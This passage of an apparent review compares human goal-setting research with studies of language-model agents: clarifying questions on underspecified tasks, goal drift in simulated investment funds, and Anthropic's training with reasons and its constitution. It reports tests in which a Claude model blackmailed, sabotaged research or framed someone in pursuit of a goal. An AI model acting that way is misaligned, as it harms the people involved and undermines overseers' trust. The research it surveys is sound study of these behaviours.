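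### Assigned and self-set targets in sport and exercise

Sport is a useful comparison because athletes pursue personal goals under a recognized authority. Fairall (1993) randomly divided 67 members of a Canadian university's track and field team into three groups. Coaches followed scripts to assign goals to one group and agree on goals with another, while the third group set its own. The athletes clearly noticed how much say they had, but commitment and the other attitudes he measured differed little between the groups.

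With about 22 athletes in each group, Fairall could easily have missed a modest difference, but he would have had a better than 95% chance of detecting one as large as Chi and colleagues found. San Diego State University's *How Goals Are Set Is Not That Important* summarizes the published version of the study, which concludes that assigned goals are no worse than participatively set ones if athletes get equally good information and the setting is supportive. Latham would have expected that result. The athletes had also chosen their sport already, so their coaches were mainly deciding how fast or how far they should aim to go.

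Self-set goals did better in a walking trial that measured activity with wearable devices rather than self-reports. The University of Pennsylvania's *ENGAGE* describes a 24-week program for more than 500 adults from lower-income neighborhoods who had heart disease or a raised risk of it. Researchers varied whether participants chose or were assigned their daily step goals, and whether the goals took effect immediately or gradually. Activity rose significantly among people who chose their own goals and started on them immediately, and the increase lasted through two months of follow-up.

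That result concerns activity, not commitment, and people may have chosen higher targets than the researchers assigned. Choosing a goal also helped only when people started on it right away. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity* finds little evidence overall that people exercise more with collaborative goals than with assigned ones. It still recommends setting goals together, because greater commitment and autonomy could keep people from dropping out.

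## When AI agents ask about an unclear task

Locke considered the exchange of information the main benefit of participation, and this benefit carries over easily to AI because it doesn't depend on a machine's motives. A language model agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, a browser or a code interpreter. If it lacks a fact that the person assigning the task knows, it can ask before it starts or while it works. How persistently it pursues a clear task is a separate matter.

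### An underspecified task

Suppose a finance manager tells an agent to make a table of last year's sales by quarter. She means her company's fiscal quarters, the first of which starts in February, but she doesn't say so, and the agent uses calendar quarters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which an agent spends 30 actions building the wrong table. A question at the second step would have prevented the mistake.

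The manager's task is underspecified, meaning it omits something the agent needs in order to do what she wants. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, sort such omissions into four kinds. She might leave out the goal (whether she wants a table or a written summary), a constraint (that cancelled orders don't count), an input (which database to use) or the context (what her company means by a quarter). An omission does no harm if the agent can find the answer itself or any choice would satisfy her, as with the font.

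### When a question is worth asking

Every question takes some of the requester's time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a rule from decision theory to this problem. The value of a question is

expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now,

and the agent should ask only if this value exceeds the cost of asking.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager means fiscal quarters and a 40% chance she means calendar quarters. A correct table is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the agent acts now, it will choose fiscal quarters, with an expected value of 0.6. If asking her would settle the matter, the expected value rises to 1, so the question is worth 0.4. If interrupting her does 0.05 worth of harm, the agent should ask. If it were already 97% sure, the question would be worth only 0.03, and it should go ahead without asking.

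The value of asking depends on the stakes as much as on the doubt. If a correct table were worth 10, the same question would be worth 4. Dong and colleagues tested their method on an animal-guessing game, where a right answer scored 1, and on diagnosing a disease, where it scored 10. Across these and two other kinds of task, with various penalties for asking, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

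A poor question is worth less because its answer may not settle which reading is right. If the manager's reply points to the right reading only 80% of the time, following it gives an expected result of 0.8. That is 0.2 more than the agent's first guess would give, so the question is worth 0.2. If the reply is right only 60% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the first guess would do equally well.

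A question can reduce uncertainty without improving the result. Suppose the sales figures are stored in two identical databases and the agent has no idea which one the manager uses. Asking about the database would remove 1 bit of uncertainty, slightly more than the 0.97 bits from asking about quarters. An agent that chose questions by information gain alone would therefore ask about the database, even though the answer couldn't change the table.

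A fact that greatly affects the outcome may still not be worth asking about if it doesn't change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candy factory whose records contain outdated prices. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the most profitable blend stays the same, so an agent choosing the blend doesn't need that price. The new price of maltose does change the most profitable blend, so the agent needs to know it.

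### Asking late, or acting first

A late question can mean rework. Suppose each of the agent's actions costs 0.01 and it starts on the table with fiscal quarters. If it asks after *k* actions, there is a 40% chance that it will have to redo them, so the question is worth

0.4 − (0.4 × 0.01 × *k*).

After 30 actions, the value has fallen from 0.4 to 0.28. If the agent has already sent the table to the company's board, the answer may be worth nothing.

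Sometimes, though, it's better for the agent to look for the answer before asking. Suppose last year's report, which the agent has to read anyway, has a 50% chance of showing which quarters the company uses. Reading it first involves no rework and saves 0.025 on average, because the agent may not need to ask.

If the manager will check a draft, the agent might do better to skip the question. Suppose correcting a wrong draft, including the rework, means a loss of 0.1. She will need to do this 40% of the time, so the average loss from acting first is 0.04, slightly less than the 0.05 for a question. The agent can make her correction easier by stating its assumption at the top of the table. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), on agents that write research reports, distinguishes stating an assumption and proceeding from both asking a question and failing to notice that anything is missing.

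### What happens when researchers remove information

Pu and colleagues created underspecified tasks from complete ones in three existing benchmarks. A language model marked the pieces of information in each instruction and estimated how much each piece mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces and ran agents on the resulting tasks to test whether this made a difference. They ended up with 285 variants. In some runs, the agent could ask questions of a second language model, which played the user and had the missing information.

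The table shows results for four of the five models on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require an agent to choose and use software tools. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved with information removed | Solved when the agent could also ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
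| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Opus 4.5 recovered more than half of its lost score by asking. But the way the researchers chose tasks exaggerates the loss. They kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and a third model had each solved at least once, which explains the scores of 100%. They also made sure that in half of the variants, agents had always failed without the missing information. The results show how much a needed fact matters, but they don't measure how often ordinary instructions lack one.

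How much an agent asks also depends on what it knows about the requester's time. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when its instructions said that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when they said that the user was very busy. Its average progress on the tasks improved by 25.6 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *AM-Bench* and checked separately whether agents finished the work and whether they kept to its constraints. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with a goal, context or constraint either missing or ambiguous. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that passes instructions and tool results to a model), for a total of 20,160 runs.

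| Instruction | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered its questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77% | 99% | 77% | |
| Goal ambiguous | 26% | 94% | 25% | 32% |
| Goal missing | 14% | 93% | 13% | 37% |
| Context ambiguous | 30% | 92% | 28% | 34% |
| Context missing | 21% | 92% | 19% | 29% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72% | 47% | 34% | 37% |
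| Constraint missing | 78% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average success on the complete task. This probably overstates the benefit of asking, because it assumes one exchange would recover everything the instruction left out.

A missing constraint is the hardest gap for an agent to notice. An agent without a goal can tell that it doesn't know what to produce. But if nobody has told it that some files are off limits, the instructions look complete, and the agent finishes the task and breaks the rule. The value-of-information rule doesn't help, because an agent that never considers that a constraint might exist will see no value in asking about it. The requester has to mention the constraint without being asked.

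Results with complete instructions can also be misleading about which model is best. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the most successful with complete instructions, but on average they came fourth and fifth of the five models with the other versions. How often an agent asks questions also depends on the harness, not just the model. Agents asked questions in about 27% of underspecified runs in one harness and in 9% to 11% in the other three.

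### How late an answer can still help

Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing fact themselves, so the results did not depend on the agent's judgment. In 84 of the LHAW variants, they inserted the fact as a message from the user at one of five points in the work. They defined these points relative to the number of actions the agent usually needed with complete instructions. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

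| Missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, code repair | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, code repair | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

They conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while information about inputs remains useful until about halfway. The tool-use tasks fit this conclusion fairly well. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark falls at the first or second action. In code repair, however, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. Perhaps an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can recover from a wrong choice of tools.

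They also state that an answer after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no answer. In the tool-use tasks, agents that learned about an input at 90% did succeed less often than agents that got no answer (25% compared with 33%), but the claim doesn't hold for either kind of information in code repair. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model. The numbers are noisy enough that agents repairing code did better when they learned about an input at 10% than when they knew it from the start.

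In a separate test, agents doing simulated office work could decide for themselves whether to ask questions. Over 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, the first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. If the tool-use results apply here, that is much too late to ask about a goal.

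### Too few questions, and often the wrong ones

Newer models also ask fairly few clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. Most of these omissions occurred in tasks that involved finding information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in about 12%, and the other models in 5% or fewer.

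Only 24% of the models' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Agents were much better at following instructions about when to check. On tasks that involved taking an action, they asked first in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action, and in 16% when the user told them to act.

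Tang and colleagues measured whether agents ask about the facts that matter. They gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses, and a simulated operator who knew facts missing from the records. In one task, the best routes depend on vehicle 1 having to be back by 10:00 but not on vehicle 2 having to be back by 10:40, though both deadlines sound equally important. Solver software worked out which facts mattered, so the researchers didn't have to rely on opinion.

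The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32% to 41% of the similar-sounding facts that didn't. On most of the largest tasks, this small difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task there and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Across all 43 tasks, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. The fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost nothing, and 98% of its first plans were impossible. When the models had every fact from the start, 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible.

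This test is harder than ordinary work because its rules let the operator answer only questions about specific things, such as a particular vehicle. An agent that asks "any other constraints?" learns nothing, but a real dispatcher would probably respond by mentioning the vehicle that has to be back early.

All these rates come from tasks in which researchers deliberately left out information. They don't show how often agents ask for clarification in ordinary use, which also depends on how complete people's instructions are.

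### Estimating the value of a question during the work

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turned the decision rule into a procedure called REVOIR, which an agent follows while it works. It requires no training. In their test with ambiguous questions, the procedure had these steps:

1. A language model lists five things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far.
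2. It drafts five possible questions.
3. For each question, it simulates the user's reply, updates the weights, and estimates how good its answer would then be.
4. It subtracts the cost of the exchange, which rises with the length of the messages.
5. It compares the best question with answering at once. If the user can correct a wrong answer, it counts the benefit of that correction too.

The agent asks only if asking is better than proceeding without an answer, and it repeats the procedure after each reply. In the sales example, it would list fiscal and calendar quarters, notice that a question about the database would not change the table, and ask about the quarters.

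The researchers also built a version that chose questions by information gain. With GPT-5.4 mini, this version and one that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a threshold both gave nearly as many correct answers as REVOIR, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 mini reason for longer without REVOIR, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little.

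They then tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, about six points more than an agent that always asked. A model trained to ask satisfied 44%. However, this version of REVOIR had seen examples of other users' preferences. Without them, REVOIR did about as well as the agent that always asked, with one-eleventh of the questions, so the examples account for its lead in satisfied preferences.

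A simpler method uses only a prompt. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report two numbers at every step: its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about whether the request is complete. The agent asks a question only when its uncertainty about the request passes a fixed threshold. An agent choosing among many similar shirts may doubt its choice even though the request is clear, and a question wouldn't help. Because the threshold ignores the stakes, the agent would need to be just as uncertain to ask before deleting a database as before buying a shirt.

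### Training a model to ask

A model can be trained to ask about unclear tasks, so that it doesn't have to simulate replies before every decision. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained two small models with a method they call CIGAsk. One training question is about a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the accompanying table has figures for both 2018 and 2019.

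The model first trains on about 1,300 example conversations. It then makes five attempts at each training question, and can question a simulated user up to three times per attempt before answering. Its score depends on three things, including how closely its final answer matches the correct one and whether it was right to ask. It gains 0.3 points for asking when the question is ambiguous, and loses 0.3 for answering an ambiguous question without asking or for asking about a clear one.

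The remaining points reward useful questions. A frozen copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without the user's reply, and the difference is

log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it).

The model's reward is 0.3 times this difference, within fixed limits. For example, if the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the difference is about 1.1 and the reward is about 0.33. If the reply only repeats the original question and the probability stays at 0.2, the reward is zero. Training then makes the choices from the better of the five attempts more likely.

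The table compares versions of the larger model on financial questions, about 16% of which are ambiguous. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely answers match the correct ones.

| Version | Score | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer at once | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to ask every time | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to decide for itself | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
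| Trained on example conversations only | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the points for when to ask | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the points for useful replies | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |

Always asking led to even worse results than never asking. When the model could choose whether to ask, it asked more often about clear questions than ambiguous ones. Vague questions were also a problem. When a simulated user asked about the loss carryforward, a prompted model replied, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and answered correctly.

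CIGAsk still asks for clarification too often. It does so on 26% of clear questions, and because clear questions are much more common than ambiguous ones in this data, about three in five of its requests for clarification are unnecessary. The training also requires labels showing which questions are ambiguous, and the models were far smaller than those in leading agents.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a similar reward to train a separate model that questions the user on an agent's behalf. Across five agents, this model raised the success rate by an average of 3.7% and added an average of only 0.3 steps per task. They found that if the simulated user reveals the goal in response to any question during training, the model gets rewarded for vague questions.

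A model that always asks for clarification will score 100% on how often it asks about vague instructions, so reporting only that rate can easily make a model look good. *CLEAT* (2026), a paper on another training method, therefore also reports how often the model was right about whether to ask. The model asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and made the right decision in 84% of all cases.

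### Planning the work together

Large projects need more than one question. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 programming tasks based on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent discusses the job with a simulated client for as long as it chooses, then writes the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every test on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%.

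For two weaker models, the researchers also varied how much the agent could learn about the job. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without talking to the client, 49% after a conversation and 75% with the full requirements in writing. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. The conversation closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between having no contact with the client and having the full requirements. Part of this gain is rather mechanical, because the tests require particular inputs and outputs, and an agent that never spoke to the client could fail by getting these wrong.

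Agents sometimes misunderstood requirements that the client had fully explained. When Li and colleagues questioned each agent after the conversation, the agents got between 3% and 6% of these requirements wrong. A supervisor can likewise misunderstand a worker's report of a bottleneck and change the wrong part of the plan.

Discussing the task before work begins matches much of what real clients do. In the original conversations with freelancers, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. The simulated client, however, starts with complete, fixed requirements, so the agent only has to extract them. Real clients often work out what they want by talking about it, and a freelancer may persuade them to change the plan. SWE-Clar doesn't test that kind of joint planning.

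People also answer less helpfully than simulated users. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions and gave them notes containing the missing facts. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary simulated operator left out that fact in 7% of its replies. Agents that do well with simulated users may therefore need to ask people more follow-up questions.

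## Whether reasons and emphasis change how language models pursue assigned goals

An agent can have all the information it needs and still do a task carelessly or stray from it. Researchers can study this in language models from behavior alone, by measuring how much of its ability a model uses and how long it keeps to a goal under pressure. They can also vary the instructions, as Latham and Erez did with their "tell" and "tell-and-sell" scripts. So far, researchers working with language models have mostly varied emphasis rather than explanation. For example, a supervisor who says "20 units an hour, and nothing else matters" makes the order firmer without giving a reason for it.

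### How much of its ability a model uses

A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with this score:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

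In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers told the models about the error and said that repeated readings would help. With blocks of 8 and 9 cm, one reading of each makes the shorter one seem taller about 20% of the time, while averaging nine readings of each does so less than 1% of the time.

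To find out what a model could achieve, the researchers first had it do nothing but estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. A random pair averages 16 cm and the best pair reaches 18. If the simulated towers average 17.6 cm and the model's real ones average 17.2, its score is

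(17.2 − 16) / (17.6 − 16) = 0.75.

A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows. Latham and colleagues adjusted for students' trial scores for much the same reason.

In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others that involved planning and building. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. All eight took fewer readings per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, which is more than any block's true height.

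A model may score low for reasons other than indifference to the goal. Developers often train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring every block nine times. Combining several steps may also be harder than doing them one at a time. The researchers checked this and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, and that the larger task's greater length did not explain the drop.

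They also told the model in some runs to "really go for it", and in others that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The first message improved results and the second made them worse, particularly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did far worse than its measuring ability would have allowed. The published comparison covers only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the tallest-tower task.

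Neither message closely resembles Latham's script, which gave a purpose for the work and an assurance that the goal was attainable. The discouraging message also contains information about the task. Extra readings are worth taking only if accuracy matters, so a model that stops measuring after being told that its answer doesn't matter may be doing what the instruction implies.

### Keeping to a goal under pressure

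Everitt and colleagues included a simple test of persistence, in which a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on goal-directedness were also more likely to rebuild. But the test gave the models no incentive to do something else.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was instructed to pursue. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund, with each step representing a quarter of trading. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first, gave the agent the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The stocks fell into two groups, so money invested for one goal could not be used for the other. News reports and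 messages from the fund's stakeholders then favored the goal the agent had not been given, though nobody directly instructed it to switch.

The main drift score compares two runs:

drift = share of the budget invested for the assigned goal without pressure − the same share with pressure.

If an agent invests 80% of its budget in line with the goal when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. The researchers counted negative differences as zero before averaging over 20 pairs of runs. Random variation can only raise this average, so a very small positive score is weak evidence of drift.

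The study compared a system prompt that stated the goal with one that also called it the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to spend its whole quarterly budget on it and completely ignore the rival goal. With the plain prompt, the four models' drift after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. The stronger prompt significantly reduced drift for every model and both goals, and nearly eliminated it.

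The wording had a large effect, but the stronger prompt did more than add emphasis. An agent told only to maximize profits has to decide what to do when the fund's own stakeholders object, and a reasonable employee might take their wishes into account. The stronger prompt removes the need to make that decision. It also forbids leaving money idle, which the drift score counts against the agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models in the study, drifted from the profit goal by more than 0.9 with the plain prompt, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the two weaker models, and the stronger prompt made a larger relative difference to the more capable pair. This pattern is easier to explain if they were responding to the stakeholders' messages than if they were pursuing the goal half-heartedly.

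Stressing the goal was not enough when agents had to change course. In another setting, all the agents had the stronger prompt and were instructed to pursue profit temporarily, as a step toward reducing emissions, then return to reducing emissions once the fund met a condition, such as reaching a given size. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money correctly after the switch and only occasionally failed to sell enough of its old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters of pursuing profit. In general, the agents were worse at selling stocks that no longer suited the goal than at buying ones that did.

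The researchers looked for the cause by changing what the agents had in their context, the text a model can draw on when it responds. Agents mostly drifted much less when the detour was replaced with filler of the same length, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. They drifted more as examples of meaningless replies accumulated in the context. Arike and colleagues therefore suspect that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier actions, though they consider the evidence only suggestive.

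They also asked each agent at the end of a run what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with the assigned one, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. Comparing the stated goal with the assigned one resembles the discrepancy measure that Tubbs and Dahl proposed for people. Agents whose reports differed more from the instruction also drifted more in their trading.

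### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading simulation with newer models. All of these models kept to the goal of profit for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations, when given a strongly worded prompt and put under the original pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

The newer models did much worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. They received the profit goal, the record of earlier trading and the resulting portfolio, and had 10 quarters to return the fund to that goal. An employee who inherits a colleague's files might have similar trouble telling the company's policy from the colleague's habits.

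The researchers measured drift differently this time, from the agent's holdings in each quarter:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget.

An agent with everything in the right stocks scores 0, one with an even split scores 0.5, and one with everything in the wrong stocks scores 1. Because the score depends on current holdings, an agent can get back to 0 by selling the stocks it inherited.

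The first two results columns in the table show whether a model consistently returned to zero drift after taking over. In the second of these, GPT-4o mini had first pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters. The last column is from a test without a handover, in which the researchers rewrote a model's own system prompt after 15 quarters to give it the opposite goal.

| Model | Recovered after a handover under pressure | Recovered after a handover with a temporary goal | Adopted the opposite goal |
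|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No | No | Usually |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No |

The "thinking" versions reason at length before they respond, which often helped but was not enough for a full recovery. However, the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also recovered completely when the temporary goal had lasted only 16 quarters.

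Most of the models that failed to recover after the temporary goal invested new money correctly but left the old holdings alone. A missing detail in the instructions could also cause this, since an agent might think its task is to invest the new budget, not to sell what the fund already owns. Menon and colleagues tested this in the handover under pressure by comparing prompts with and without an explicit requirement to use the whole budget, including stocks already held. GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently only when the prompt included the requirement, so part of its apparent weak persistence was uncertainty about the task. For most other models the requirement made little or no difference, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more with it.

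Models that obeyed the system prompt were not consistently better at resisting drift. When the system prompt set one goal and the user's first message set the opposite one, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all 10 runs, although with so few runs the true rate could be as low as about 70%. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, but readily inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, but switched goals reliably when the system prompt changed.

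The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini in this setting, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Persistence isn't always desirable, though, and many people would think better of an agent that abandoned this goal.

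### Adding a reason to an instruction

None of these experiments tested whether giving a reason helps. In the setting with a temporary goal, Arike and colleagues told agents that pursuing profit for a while would serve the main goal. But they told every agent this, so they had no comparison group that received the order without a reason.

Comparing goals assigned with and without reasons would need careful design, because a reason usually gives the agent information about what the requester wants. Suppose the finance manager asks one agent for a table of last year's sales by quarter, and another for the same table "because the board will compare it with our annual report". The second agent can infer that she means fiscal quarters, that the totals should match the report, and that mistakes would be embarrassing. It will probably produce a better table even if it works no harder. Locke similarly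 argued that the benefits of participation come mainly from shared information.

The same problem affected the 1988 experiments, because students who heard that a goal was attainable learned something about the task. Latham and Erez could at least ask the students how committed and confident they were. Researchers can ask a model the same questions, but its answers may reflect the wording of the prompt.

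An experimenter could reduce the problem by spelling out everything the reason implies and giving those facts to both groups. One agent would be told to make a table by fiscal quarter that matches the annual report, and the other would get the same instructions plus the sentence about the board. If the second agent checked its figures more often, that could be because it learned the table is important, but not because it better understood which table to make. It is hard to remove information about importance from a reason without leaving the reason with no content.

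A third agent could propose its own standard, such as how many figures to check against the records, and agree on one with the manager. To keep the goals equal, the experimenter would assign the agreed standard to the other two agents, as Latham did with students. Everitt, Arike, Menon and their colleagues did not compare a bare order, an explained order and a negotiated goal in this way, so their results can't show whether Latham and Erez's conclusion about people also holds for language models.

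### Reasons in training

There is more direct evidence about giving reasons in training, which changes the model itself and not just the instruction it receives. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to stop them from misbehaving in pursuit of a goal. The tests gave an agent a strong goal and an opportunity to advance it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took that opportunity in 22% of cases on average.

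The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant in a similar situation behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant also behaved well but more often discussed the ethical considerations behind its choice. The best version of this training lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of the same material lowered it to about 1%.

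The two sets of examples differed in more than whether they contained reasons. To produce the second set, the researchers instructed the model to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, then removed these instructions before training. The examples therefore also expressed those principles, and equally long reasoning about something else might not have worked. This hardly matters for preventing misconduct, but it makes the result weaker evidence about reasons in general.

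A second experiment used about a thirtieth as much material, made up of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. This also brought the rate down to about 1%. When the researchers skipped the last step of preparing the conversations, in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, the rate was 19%. The quality of the explanation seems to have mattered a great deal, as it did in the physical education class where a vague reason produced guilt but little interest.

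Training on reasons may also carry over better to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations much like the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

These results concern how a model pursues a goal, not how hard it tries. The training made Claude less willing to do whatever its assigned goal seemed to require. By contrast, a supervisor who explains a production target usually hopes the worker will let fewer things stop them from meeting it.

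### Explaining the rules and asking for comments

According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's earlier guidelines for its models were a list of separate principles, but the company came to think that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways. The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is a long document that Anthropic uses in training. In it, Anthropic favors judgment over strict rules and tries to give reasons for the rules it keeps.

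Askell and colleagues expect rules that come with reasons to carry over better to unforeseen situations. They give the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest. The model might learn more broadly to protect itself instead of helping the person. They also argue that values which others merely impose tend to be brittle under pressure. Erez and Kanfer had made a similar point about workers whose goals feel imposed.

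The document is closer to "tell and sell" than to negotiation. Askell and colleagues hope Claude will agree with their reasons, but a few absolute prohibitions and the requirement not to undermine human oversight apply even if it doesn't. They acknowledge that asking a model to act in ways its own ethics might reject is uncomfortable.

Several Claude models did comment on drafts and in many cases wrote first-draft text, and Anthropic asks its current models for feedback on the document. Such comments could be useful as information, for instance by revealing that a passage is ambiguous. But they give a model little say in its own guidelines, because the models that comment are generally not the ones that later train on the result. In this respect the later models resemble Latham's students who were given goals that other people had negotiated. Askell and colleagues write that a model may eventually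 contribute to the document while training on it.

Anthropic has also asked finished models what they think of the document. A web guide with the same title, *Claude's Constitution*, summarizes the results from the system card (the company's report) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave each of four models the full text 25 times and asked whether they endorsed it, what they would change and which provision was weakest. Claude Mythos Preview opened with "yes" every time. Claude Opus 4.6 also endorsed the text consistently, after discussing its tensions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of its responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%, although a response without an endorsement isn't necessarily a rejection.

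Models' agreement with values that Anthropic trained them on may show only that the training worked. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so rates of agreement might change with the wording of the question. The models' criticisms could be more informative than their endorsements, since Anthropic can judge a suggested change on its merits.

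Anthropic is also not bound to act on the models' feedback. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi wants the company to promise to consult the latest Claude Opus model and Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, about any change, and to say publicly if it overrides either of them.

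## Whether an instructed language model can be committed to a goal

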